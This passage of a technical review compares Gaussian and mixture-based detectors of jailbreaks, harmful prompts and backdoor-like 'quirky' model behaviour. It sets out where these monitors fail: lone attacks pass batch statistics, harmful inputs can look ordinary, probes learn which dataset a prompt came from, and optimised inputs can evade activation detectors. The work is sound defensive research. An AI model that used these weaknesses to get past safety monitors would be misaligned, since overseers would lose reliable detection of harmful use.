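The update experiments do not measure this, because they used only the 992 jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged, which excludes missed attacks and ordinary prompts. Under those conditions, the guardrail reached its best detection rate on a new type of attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for the larger LlamaGuard. The guardrail's F1 score on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts, which balances precision against the share of cases caught, stayed at about 85%.

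### How the designs differ

The four systems use density scores for different decisions, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Method | What the developer fits | Fitting examples | Support test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPS | Two one-dimensional Gaussians per neuron | 700 or 5,000 per group | None | Posterior above one half, with equal priors |
| Gaussian Core LoRA | A diagonal mixture of unwanted prompts | 1,000 per concept | Opens inside the support | 90th or 95th percentile of fitting distances |
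| O3 | One Gaussian per layer, plus cosine similarity | About 32 to 320 per request on TOFU | Opens most near the typical distance | Soft weight from fitting and held-out distances |
| AdaptiveGuard | Two means with a shared covariance | 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe | Opens outside the support | 99th percentile of fitting distances |

GAPS uses the simplest densities, with only two parameters per Gaussian, but it relies on a separate token gate to recognise the context. Gaussian Core LoRA and O3 fit only unwanted examples, which suits a developer who cannot collect representative harmless data. But they have no density for harmless examples to compare against, so a harmless prompt that closely resembles the unwanted ones will trigger the intervention. All of these thresholds depend on the fitting data and may fail when inputs change.

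### Which experiments isolate the gate

The GAPS experiments come closest to isolating the gate's effect. They add each neuron-level gate separately to the same steering method and compare the results under the same limits on lost capability. They also compare the token gates with always-on steering, in separate curves. Fereidouni and colleagues did not test the posterior gate without a token gate, so the value of the posterior gate alone is unknown.

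Gong and colleagues compared their full method with a standard LoRA, a version with hard assignment to one component, and a version with a simpler correction matrix. None of these comparisons removes only the support gate. The standard LoRA left 15.3% of images from violent prompts unsafe, compared with 5.5% for the full method, but it also lacked the prompt-dependent correction. The percentile experiment shows that the gate's width matters, but even the widest setting kept the gate.

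Gao and colleagues tested the parts of their detector and compared hard with soft gating, but their main ablations do not include applying the same adapter at full strength to every input. The other unlearning methods they compared against changed the whole model and used different training objectives, so the advantage over them may come from the adapter as well as the gate.

AdaptiveGuard compares guardrails with and without updates, which measures the value of updating but not the value of using the density score to choose which prompts to update on. Testing the latter would require comparing updates on flagged prompts with the same number of updates on randomly chosen ones. The evaluation of posterior-based attenuation doesn't isolate the effect of the density model either, because the attenuation acts on all neurons in a layer, while the masking methods it was compared with act only on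 the most active ones.

A cleaner experiment would keep one trained adapter or steering vector fixed and run it three ways: always on, gated by the density score, and switched on at random for the same share of inputs as the density gate. The random version matters because any gate that stays closed most of the time will protect unrelated outputs, even if its score carries no information.

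## How well do these detectors find harmful and anomalous inputs?

Chen and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, compared seven detectors on six language models. They fitted each detector to safe data alone, using 80% of it for fitting and the other 20% as negatives in testing. The safe data combined mathematics, coding, general-knowledge and instruction-following datasets with the safe parts of the benchmarks used for testing. The unsafe data, about 314,000 examples per model, came from BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (toxic and hateful language) and HarmBench (attacks produced by eight algorithms).

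The activation came from the last token of the model's response, so these detectors work only after the model has answered. The safe data also included the model's correct refusals of HarmBench attacks, so part of what the detectors detect may be whether the model complied.

The table shows the AUROC averaged over the three unsafe sources and, in brackets, the share of unsafe examples caught at a 5% false-positive rate. The two "mask" methods are Chen and colleagues' own.

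| Model | One Gaussian | Mixture | Frequency mask | Learned mask | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 (45.8%) | 0.881 (66.4%) | 0.914 (67.5%) | 0.896 (68.5%) | 0.993 (96.4%) |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.913 (40.9%) | 0.906 (38.1%) | 0.937 (45.7%) | 0.912 (45.0%) | 0.972 (90.5%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 (45.8%) | 0.942 (63.9%) | 0.915 (42.9%) | 0.917 (58.1%) | 0.993 (95.7%) |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 (42.1%) | 0.925 (72.5%) | 0.900 (53.5%) | 0.919 (71.9%) | 0.990 (94.8%) |
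| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 (64.1%) | 0.861 (62.4%) | 0.856 (26.4%) | 0.904 (64.2%) | 0.983 (94.2%) |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 (26.4%) | 0.780 (34.3%) | 0.762 (28.7%) | 0.794 (35.9%) | 0.982 (87.6%) |

The probe's advantage over the other detectors looks modest in AUROC but large at a usable threshold. At such a threshold on LLaMA3, the single Gaussian misses about 59% of unsafe examples, compared with under 10% for the probe.

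The probe in the table used features from a sparse autoencoder, while the Gaussian and the mixture used the raw activations. A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.959 to 0.988 and a detection rate of 69% to 93%, so most of the gap between the probe and the density models remains when the inputs are the same.

The mixture had a higher AUROC than the single Gaussian on three models and a lower one on the other three. At a 5% false-positive rate, it had a higher true-positive rate on four of the six. But the single Gaussian had a full covariance matrix and the mixture's components had diagonal ones, so each comparison changes both the number of components and the type of covariance. Chen and colleagues tried mixtures of 3, 5, 10, 50 and 100 components but did not test a single diagonal Gaussian, which would have helped separate the two effects.

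The settings of each method were also chosen by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. A developer with only safe data could not choose settings this way and might get somewhat worse results. For the mixture, the best number of components was 10 on three models, 50 on Qwen2, and 100, the largest number tried, on Qwen3 and Gemma.

Three other ways of modelling safe data generally did worse. At the 5% threshold, a one-class support vector machine caught 69.4% on Ministral, the best result of any safe-only method, but only 18.5% on LLaMA3. Two neural networks trained to map safe examples close to one or more centres had AUROCs between 0.389 and 0.712.

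### Detectors on sparse features

Chen and colleagues' methods start from a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which only a few dozen to a few hundred are active for any one input. The frequency-mask method has four steps:

1. Convert every safe activation to sparse features.
2. Group the results into 50 to 200 clusters with *k*-means.
3. Find the features that are active most often in the safe data, and ignore the rest. The number kept ranged from 25 to 400.
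4. Score a new input by the sum of the absolute differences between its kept features and those of the nearest cluster centre.

The learned-mask method instead learns which autoencoder features to use for each cluster. On four of the models, it also trains a small adapter. Its score is the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the activation from the chosen features.

One of these two methods had the best AUROC of the safe-only detectors on four models, and the mixture had the best on Qwen3 and GPT-oss. The averages over the five larger models were very close: 0.893 for the single Gaussian, 0.903 for the mixture, 0.904 for the frequency mask and 0.909 for the learned mask.

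Ignoring the rarer features substantially improved the frequency-mask method's AUROC on only two of the six models. Including all features lowered the AUROC from 0.900 to 0.781 on GPT-oss and from 0.856 to 0.766 on Gemma, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four.

Unsafe inputs mostly activated the same features as safe inputs, but at different strengths. Within a typical cluster, safe and unsafe examples shared at least 94% of the features that were active in most examples of either group. A detector that recorded only which features were active would therefore have missed the difference.

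Chen and colleagues also tried using a Mahalanobis distance within each cluster, which is close to a Gaussian mixture with full covariances. This lowered the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.848 on LLaMA3 and from 0.915 to 0.770 on Qwen3, but raised it slightly on Gemma. They attribute the drops to having too few examples per cluster to estimate the covariances well, even with about 165,000 examples overall.

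The choice of layer could matter more than the choice of detector. Against HarmBench alone, the frequency mask had an AUROC of 0.956 at layer 25 of LLaMA3, the layer used in the main results, but 0.799 at layer 24 and 0.785 at layer 28. On Gemma, it had an AUROC of 0.828 at the layer used in the main results and 0.963 at layer 12. The other settings were not reselected for each new layer, which may exaggerate the drops on LLaMA3. Still, a difference of 0.03 between two detectors at one layer is weak evidence that one is better.

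### Why the distance falls behind a probe

Suppose ordinary activations have *d* independent directions with variance 1 each, and harmful activations are the same except for a shift of *s* standard deviations along one direction. An ordinary *D*² has mean *d* and variance 2*d*. A harmful one has mean *d* + *s*² and variance 2*d* + 4*s*². The difference between a random harmful score and a random ordinary one therefore has mean *s*² and variance 4(*d* + *s*²), and it is nearly Gaussian when *d* is large. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

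AUROC ≈ Φ(*s*² / (2√(*d* + *s*²)))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

For *d* = 4,096 and *s* = 4, the distance has an AUROC of Φ(16/128.2) = Φ(0.125), or about 0.55. A probe along the right direction compares two Gaussians whose means are 4 standard deviations apart, so its AUROC is Φ(4/√2) = 0.998. At a 5% false-positive rate, the distance detects about 7% of the harmful activations and the probe detects 99%.

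The distance includes all the information the probe uses, but it adds the one informative direction to 4,095 directions of noise. The shift along the informative direction would have to be about 13 standard deviations for the distance to reach an AUROC of 0.9.

The probe's advantage depends on knowing the direction, and a developer has to estimate it from examples. If the direction runs from the average of *m* harmless examples to the average of *m* harmful ones, noise in the averages tilts it away from the true one. The separation along the estimated direction is then about

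*s*² / √(*s*² + 2*d*/*m*)

standard deviations instead of *s*. With 700 examples per group, the AUROC on new examples is still 0.98. It is 0.87 with 100 per group and 0.71 with 20.

A developer with 20 attacks and plenty of ordinary traffic can do better, because the ordinary average is then known almost exactly and 2*d*/*m* becomes *d*/*m*. If the covariance is also estimated from the ordinary traffic, the AUROC in this example rises to 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a distance that ignores the 20 attacks. This method is the shared-covariance log-likelihood ratio described earlier. It would not help against a different attack that shifts activations in another direction, while the distance would still have an AUROC of 0.55.

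In Chen and colleagues' real data, unsafe examples must differ from safe ones in more ways than a single shift. On LLaMA3, the probe's AUROC of 0.972 corresponds to a shift of 2.7 standard deviations. In 4,096 dimensions, that shift alone would give the distance an AUROC of only 0.52, but they measured 0.913.

If harmful activations had the same mean as ordinary ones but just 4.3% more variance in every direction, the distance would have an AUROC of about 0.91, while a linear probe would be at chance because the means are equal. The distance is good at detecting a tiny change in all directions but poor at detecting a large change in only one. The variety of the unsafe examples could also hurt the probe, since different harms may shift activations in different directions and a single probe has to fit them all with one direction.

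Reducing the dimension limits this dilution. In LLaMA3's sparse features, 22 principal components explained 90% of the variance within a typical cluster of safe examples. With 22 independent directions, the distance detects a shift of 4 standard deviations with an AUROC of about 0.91 instead of 0.55, if the reduction keeps the direction of the shift.

### Reducing the activation to one angle

The detector in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* reduces each activation to a single angle and scores only that, so other directions add no noise.

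If the safe and harmful angles given earlier for Qwen3.5-0.8B are both Gaussian, a two-sided detector fitted to the safe angles has an AUROC of about 0.98. At a 5% false-positive rate, its upper cut-off is 1.70 radians, and nearly all the harmful angles, which average 1.80 radians, lie above it.

This result depends on harmful prompts differing from safe ones in the one number the developer kept, the angle. The method uses only safe prompts to set the direction, so the direction may be unrelated to harm, and a harmful prompt with an ordinary angle would pass. All the harmful prompts in that test came from AdvBench, which was also the easiest of six attack sets for the next detector, so the 0.98 may not carry over to more varied attacks.

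### Neighbourhood statistics from separate encoders

*Trust The Typical* also fits its detector, T3, to safe text alone, but T3 does not use the activations of the model it protects. It runs each prompt through three separate sentence encoders, which are models that turn a text into a single vector. T3 can therefore protect a model whose activations the developer cannot access, but it cannot detect anything that appears only inside that model, such as a hidden trigger with innocent wording.

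T3 then compares the vector with a reference set of safe texts. Each text has a neighbourhood, a ball just large enough to contain its *k* nearest neighbours. For each encoder, T3 computes four statistics:

- Precision is 1 if the new text lies in the neighbourhood of at least one safe text, and 0 otherwise.
- Density counts how many safe texts' neighbourhoods contain the new text, divided by *k* times the number of safe texts.
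- Recall is the share of safe texts that lie in the new text's own neighbourhood.
- Coverage is 1 if at least one safe text lies in that neighbourhood, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers use three encoders to turn each text into 12 numbers. They fit a Gaussian mixture to the numbers from safe texts and use the negative log-density as the score. They use BIC to choose the number of components from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, up to a limit set by the sample size. They also test a one-class support vector machine in place of the mixture.

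BIC is hard to rely on here because precision and coverage can only be 0 or 1. If every text in a component has precision 1, the component has no variance in that entry, so the variance floor determines the score. Under scikit-learn's default floor of 10⁻⁶, a text with precision 0 lies 1,000 standard deviations from that component, which lowers its log-density by 500,000 nats. The mixture can then behave much like a list of the combinations of zeros and ones that occur in safe data, and the number of components is little indication of how many kinds of safe text there are.

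### The effect of the test batch

The same prompt can get different recall and coverage scores in different test batches, because its neighbours in the batch, not those in the reference set, determine the size of its neighbourhood. *Trust The Typical* proves that a safe text's expected recall is *k*/*n* in a batch of *n* texts. With *k* = 5, expected recall falls from 0.05 in a batch of 100 to 0.005 in a batch of 1,000.

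A bigger problem is that recall and coverage cannot detect a lone attack in a batch of ordinary prompts. Suppose a batch contains one attack and 1,000 ordinary prompts from the same distribution as the reference texts. The attack's neighbourhood extends to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the batch, which is an ordinary prompt. Since ordinary prompts and reference texts have the same distribution, their distances from the attack do too. On average, about 5 in 1,000 reference texts therefore fall within the neighbourhood, the same as for an ordinary prompt, however far away the attack lies.

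In a batch full of similar attacks, each attack's nearest neighbours are other attacks. The neighbourhoods are small and contain no safe texts, so both statistics fall to zero. The statistics therefore detect groups of attacks. The paper's proofs assume this situation, since they treat the whole batch as draws from one distribution.

Much of T3's accuracy comes from recall and coverage. In an ablation on four benchmarks, precision and density alone had false-positive rates (FPR@95) of 21% to 35%, compared with 0.1% to 3.9% for recall and coverage alone and 0.1% to 1.6% for all four together. The 21% to 35% range is probably the better guide for a service that receives attacks one at a time. A developer could avoid the dependence by measuring each new text's neighbourhood against a fixed second set of safe texts, but a lone attack would then always look ordinary on recall and coverage.

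### T3's results and baselines

The main experiments used about 40,000 safe prompts. The table compares the AUROC of T3's mixture with that of a Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary Gaussian mixture, both applied directly to sentence vectors. The last column gives the best result among the trained safety classifiers and commercial moderation services compared.

| Benchmark | Mahalanobis | Ordinary mixture | T3 mixture | Best safety classifier |
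|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Davidson | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| HASOC | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| HatEval | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| OffensEval | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AdvBench | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| BeaverTails | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| HarmBench | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
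| JailbreakBench | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| XSTest | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

T3 did well on the six benchmarks of toxic and hateful language. On the six benchmarks of harmful requests and attacks, it was clearly ahead only on AdvBench. The support vector machine did better than the mixture on all six toxicity benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.963 to 0.994, and on two of the other six. T3's advantage over the other density methods therefore comes mainly from the neighbourhood statistics rather than the mixture.

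The paper defines FPR@95 in the usual way, as a share of the safe prompts, but its reported figures appear to follow the older convention and give the share of harmful texts that the detector accepts. In a test with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, the reported FPR@95 is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the safe prompts. In another test, with 600 toxic and 1,500 safe prompts, the reported 22.17% matches 133 of the toxic prompts but again no whole number of the safe ones.

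On that reading, T3's mixture caught 79% to 97% of toxic texts at a 5% false-alarm rate. It caught 84% of AdvBench, but only 46% of JailbreakBench, 41% of MaliciousInstruct, 33% of HarmBench, 22% of BeaverTails and 19% of XSTest.

Some of the baselines' AUROCs are far below 0.5, meaning that harmful requests looked more typical than safe ones. The requests in these benchmarks may be shorter and simpler than most ordinary prompts, which could place them nearer the centre of the Gaussian. Reversing the distance score would have given an AUROC of 0.75 on BeaverTails, but a developer without harmful examples would have had no reason to reverse it. A two-sided test might have caught some of these requests.

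The distance can also do much better on an easier task. In the paper's illustration, which used 10,000 safe texts from a single instruction dataset, it separated safe texts from toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.944. The main experiments mixed safe texts from several sources, and this broader range may have made toxic texts stand out less.

A detector's performance can depend mostly on how separable the safe and harmful texts are. When both came from one dataset of preferred and rejected responses, no method did much better than chance. In most of the other tests, the two groups came from different collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

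### Models trained to make mistakes

Detectors of harmful text can often rely on the topic or wording of the input. A harder test is to detect when a model reasons differently about similar questions. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues created "quirky" language models to test this. They fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to apply a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". A detector fitted to the model's activations on "Alice" prompts then had to flag its activations on "Bob" prompts.

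Every normal example contained "Alice" and no anomalous one did, so a detector could succeed just by checking for the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on difficult questions with twelve other names of each kind. With the extra names, the Mahalanobis distance did no better on any dataset except modular addition, and often did much worse.

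They fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on tasks such as arithmetic, capital cities, the populations of cities and the sentiment of a text. They left out the combinations where a model had not learned the faulty rule, since there was no anomaly to find. In the setting they call online, a detector has only the trusted examples. In the offline setting, it also has the unlabelled test examples. Three of the offline detectors used Gaussians in different ways:

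- A likelihood ratio compares a Gaussian fitted to the trusted data with one fitted to the test data.
- A two-component mixture starts from those two Gaussians and refines them by expectation–maximisation.
- The "quantum entropy" score rescales the test data by the trusted covariance, finds the direction with the most excess variance, and combines the distance along that direction with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

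On Mistral, the average AUROC over the tasks was 0.936 for quantum entropy, 0.828 for the likelihood ratio and 0.778 for the mixture. On Llama, quantum entropy reached 0.791.

Refining the two Gaussians with expectation–maximisation made detection worse. The algorithm fits the two groups that best describe the test questions, and these groups may differ by topic or answer instead of separating Alice from Bob. The fixed likelihood ratio keeps one Gaussian tied to trusted behaviour.

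Quantum entropy's success fits the dilution argument, because the method gives more weight to the direction where anomalies are concentrated. But the method works only when anomalies are common. If half the test examples are shifted by 4 standard deviations, the variance along that direction rises from 1 to 5. If only one in a thousand is shifted, the variance rises to 1.016, an increase that would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise in thousands of dimensions.

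### Results by task

The task often affected scores more than the detector did. Scores were generally higher on arithmetic tasks. On Llama, the average AUROC was below 0.8 on every non-arithmetic dataset and close to chance on many. The poor results included the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. Anomalies were usually easier to detect when the faulty behaviour differed more from the normal behaviour.

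The population task had another flaw. The correct answer was always "true" for the easy questions with Alice-like names and never "true" for the difficult ones. A detector fitted to the easy questions could therefore flag every test question as unusual, whichever name it contained.

Changing the method seldom helped much on a difficult task. Scores from the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. Detectors that used quite different features, such as estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer, also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Detection worked best where a flat boundary could separate the two kinds of activation.

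Johnston and colleagues also split the test questions by whether the faulty rule gave the right answer. On Llama, quantum entropy had an AUROC of 0.806 where Alice and Bob agreed and 0.766 where they disagreed. The detector was therefore responding to the presence of a Bob-like character, or to the reasoning that went with it, rather than to wrong answers themselves. This is an advantage for discovering a hidden mode of behaviour before it causes errors, but a drawback for filtering out wrong answers.

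In preliminary experiments, Johnston and colleagues found that a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, performed worse than the plain distance, so they did not pursue it. Mallen and colleagues had found the same. Fine-tuning may explain the result, because the quirky models had been fine-tuned on their tasks, and in Ren and colleagues' tests the relative distance lost its advantage after task-specific training. Possibly, the faulty rule also changes activations along directions that the background already covers, so the subtraction removes the signal along with the noise.

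### When a mixture beats one Gaussian

*Trust The Typical* provides the closest comparison between a single Gaussian, scored by Mahalanobis distance, and an ordinary Gaussian mixture. Their AUROCs differed by less than 0.004 on all 12 benchmarks. The mixture's eight components shared a covariance, so it could differ appreciably from the single Gaussian along at most seven independent directions in the 1,024-dimensional space of sentence vectors.

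A calculation shows how much the number of directions matters. Suppose ordinary activations form two equal clusters whose centres are 8 standard deviations apart, and anomalies lie midway between them with the same spread as a cluster. This is an ideal case for a mixture. The AUROCs are approximately:

| Independent directions | One Gaussian | Mixture of two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

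Using a mixture instead of a single Gaussian makes a useless detector good in 10 dimensions, but it hardly helps in 4,096, even when both clusters are fitted perfectly. The dilution that weakens the Mahalanobis distance in high dimensions weakens the mixture too.

Mixtures are therefore most promising on a few informative measurements, as in the hallucination detector with three inputs. They can also help in the full space if the clusters differ in spread, because those differences add up over many directions. That might be why Chen and colleagues' mixture did much better than the single Gaussian on GPT-oss, though the switch from a full to a diagonal covariance could also explain it.

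A developer can distinguish between the two explanations by fitting a single Gaussian and a mixture to the same vectors, with the same covariance type. A developer who has a few labelled anomalies should compare the two models on the share of anomalies caught at the intended false-positive rate as well as on AUROC. On Ministral, the mixture had a slightly lower AUROC than the single Gaussian, but it caught 66% of unsafe examples at the 5% threshold, while the single Gaussian caught 46%.

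## What happens when new data differ from the fitting data?

In most of the tests described so far, the ordinary examples came from the same sources as the fitting set. In practice, a detector is used on new topics and with new kinds of user, and the developer may change the model or its prompts. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any such change between the fitting data and the new data.

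New data that differ from the fitting data can cause five kinds of failure. The detector may flag harmless inputs because they are unfamiliar, or pass harmful ones because they look ordinary. It may respond to which dataset a text came from instead of the text's content. Its threshold may stop giving the intended false-positive rate, and the activation vectors may change in length.

### A Gaussian detector on a new camera

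Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, measured how well detectors of unusual surveillance footage work on a camera they were not fitted to. Each detector was fitted to ordinary footage from one dataset and had to find unusual frames, such as those with a cyclist on a footpath. Four pre-trained image networks turned the frames into vectors. One detector fitted a single Gaussian with a shrunken covariance matrix, and the other measured the distance to the nearest ordinary frames. The AUROCs, averaged over three datasets and the four networks, were:

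| Detector | Same dataset | Different dataset | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.704 | 0.497 | 0.354 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.707 | 0.505 | 0.374 |

The two detectors make very different assumptions but failed equally, so the Gaussian assumption probably did not cause the failure. Rashidi attributes the failure to the features, which describe the scene more than the unusual event. In a larger test with four datasets, the network that did best on familiar scenes also dropped the most on new ones, from 0.725 to 0.490.

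Some pairs of datasets gave results clearly below chance, and the formula for the distance suggests why. Suppose the new camera shifts every frame by a vector δ, and an unusual event shifts the frame by a further vector *h*, both measured in standard deviations. The new camera adds |δ|² to the expected *D*² of an ordinary frame. For an unusual frame, the total added is

|δ + *h*|² = |δ|² + |*h*|² + 2δ·*h*

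If δ has length 20 and *h* has length 4, |*h*|² is 16, while 2δ·*h* can range from −160 to 160. An event that moves a frame even slightly back towards the old camera's average can therefore make that frame look more ordinary than the frames around it.

The detectors were only moderately accurate to begin with, and most of the datasets showed a single scene. A detector fitted to many kinds of text may lose less accuracy on a new kind, but the experiment did not test language models.

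### Harmless inputs that look unfamiliar

*Trust The Typical* counts off-topic queries as out-of-distribution, along with toxic text and attacks. This suits an assistant that should answer only banking questions. But a general-purpose assistant receives harmless questions on every subject, and any subject missing from the fitting set could cause false alarms. For this reason, one of Chen and colleagues' detectors fell below chance when tested with two harmless datasets missing from its fitting set.

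The problem is worse in high dimensions because the distance adds up small differences across all entries. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent entries, and a new harmless source shifts the mean of each entry by 0.2 standard deviations. No single entry looks unusual, but the expected *D*² rises by 4,096 × 0.04, or 164. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate on familiar text would flag about 56% of the new text. The scores of a linear probe whose direction is unrelated to the new source would typically shift by only 0.2 standard deviations, which would move its false-positive rate from 5% to about 7% or 3%, depending on the sign of the shift.

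Rashidi's results weakly support the obvious remedy of using more varied fitting data. One of the four datasets, ShanghaiTech, covers several scenes. Nearest-neighbour detectors fitted to it ranked first on two of three test sets and second on the third, but their AUROCs were only 0.54 to 0.59.

More varied fitting data also widen the density. If the activations have a variance of 1 within each source, and the source means have a variance of 3 along some direction, the pooled variance along that direction is 4. A harmful shift of 4 standard deviations within one source is then only 2 standard deviations of the pooled data. The detector raises fewer false alarms on new harmless text but misses more harmful text. A mixture with one component per source could avoid some of these misses if each source has enough examples.

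Another remedy is to stop treating unfamiliarity as harm. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) compared scores from neural density models with scores from a classifier on recordings of brain activity. They altered the recordings in controlled ways, such as swapping channels or filtering out some frequencies. The density models were much better at recognising altered recordings than the classifier's scores, which mostly failed. But both kinds of score helped predict which diagnoses would be wrong, because some errors came from unfamiliar recordings and others from familiar but difficult ones.

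The same division could work for a language model. A supervised probe would estimate harm, and a density score would indicate whether the input was familiar enough to trust the probe. Unfamiliar inputs could then go to a slower check instead of being refused automatically. False alarms would affect users less, although the extra checks would still require resources.

### Harmful inputs that look ordinary

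A density fitted to ordinary data cannot detect harmful inputs whose activations fall where ordinary ones are common, as those of a cyberattack request that resembles routine programming might. Recalibrating the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that flags such a request also flags many ordinary inputs.

The density models in Bomatter and Gouk's tests became more accurate as the alterations became more severe. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best type of detector changed with the size of the shift. In their convolutional image classifiers, scores based on the classifier's margin between classes worked best for images close to the training data. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less similar to that data. In fine-tuned vision transformers, scores based on reconstruction error did best.

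They then used eight measurements of how tightly a new network's features cluster by class to try to predict which detectors would suit it. The measurements required no unfamiliar images. Compared with any single fixed choice, the best detector on the predicted shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best available detector by 55% to 80%. However, a developer without unfamiliar images would not know which detector on the shortlist was best, so the practical gain would be smaller.

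In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) warn that inputs optimised against activation-based detectors, including those that use the Mahalanobis distance, can evade them. They therefore propose a detector that doesn't use activations, but makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted examples. In language models with several types of hidden trigger, it had an AUROC of at least 0.98. It takes far more computation than finding a distance from existing activations, because it has to run the model many times with different weights.

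### Detectors that respond to the corpus

A probe can separate safe from harmful training data without detecting harm. If all the harmful examples come from one collection and all the safe ones from another, the probe can separate them by any consistent difference in length or phrasing.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful questions from BeaverTails. The probes were more than 99% accurate on held-out examples from the same two sources. On HarmBench, a different set of harmful prompts, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 29.0% and the probe for Gemma-3-4B only 29.5%. When the harmful training examples came from another dataset, the probe for Gemma-3-27B recognised 0%.

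The Llama and Gemma-3-4B probes trained on BeaverTails also flagged about 14% and 15% of the prompts in Dolly, a different set of ordinary instructions, so they flagged unseen harmful prompts only about twice as often as unseen harmless ones.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful parts of harmful prompts, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. After GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless versions, the probes correctly accepted 83% to 100% of them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Some of the rewrites are odd English and still close to the original request, so flagging them might be reasonable, but that would not explain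 why rephrasing had such a large effect.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used a more direct test. They applied two harm probes to two collections of harmless text and measured how well each probe's scores separated the collections. A probe that responded only to harm would have an AUROC near 0.5.

| Probe | Harmful against harmless prompts | Two harmless collections |
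|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.643 | 0.866 |
| Middle layer | 0.933 | 0.792 |

The early-layer probe was better at identifying which collection a prompt came from than at identifying harm. The middle-layer probe did detect harm in a benchmark where the harmless prompts were written to match the harmful ones, but its scores still depended heavily on the prompt's source.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

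*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect across 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts, about 105,000 examples in total. Ordinary cross-validation puts examples from every collection in both the training and the test data. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains on all but one collection, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each collection.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier identified an example's source dataset 96.6% of the time from sparse features and 89% of the time from raw activations. For evaluation, Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17. Eleven of these were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the source of their examples was enough to know the label. But the AUROC still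 dropped by 12.5 points on datasets with a real mixture of harmful and harmless examples, so the single-class datasets cannot fully explain the drop.

The training data explain part of the difference between an AUROC of 0.912 and a detection rate of 29%, since Wang and colleagues used only one harmful source. The threshold explains another part. When Fomin left HarmBench out, the Llama probe's accuracy on it was only 43% at the default threshold. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), a later study with a similar design, reported an AUROC of about 0.81 for a Llama probe on HarmBench. The probe still ranked most harmful prompts above most harmless ones, but many of them fell below a threshold chosen on other data.

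Leaving datasets out measures the problem but does not fix it. Fomin also tried standard fixes, such as reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and projecting out the directions that identify the source, but none closed the gap. Projection may fail because those directions partly overlap with the ones that identify harm.

David and Fomin had more success by changing the activations. They added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, and read the probe at the end of the instruction. This raised the AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". In Gemma, harmful prompts from different sources moved the activations in different directions without the instruction, and adding it brought these directions closer together. The AUROC of a probe on a source left out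 of its training then rose from 0.74 to 0.93. In Llama and Qwen the directions already agreed well, so there was less room for improvement. None of these studies tried the instruction with a density model, but it could help there too if it also makes ordinary activations more alike.

### Do the corpus results apply to density models?

All of these corpus studies used supervised probes. How far they carry over depends on which data the developer fits the density to.

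A log-likelihood ratio between a harmful and a harmless Gaussian with a shared covariance is a linear probe, built from the difference between the two groups' averages. If the groups come from different collections, that difference includes everything that distinguishes the collections on average. With separate covariances, the ratio can also distinguish the collections by their spread, since one may be more uniform than the other.

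A density fitted only to harmful examples is also likely to reflect their format. When Wang and colleagues plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variance, the harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites lay in the same region, while prompts from other datasets formed separate clusters. A Gaussian fitted to the harmful prompts would probably give the rewrites a high density, so a gate that uses this density would open on them. The Gaussian might also give a low density to harmful prompts from other datasets, in which case the gate would stay closed.

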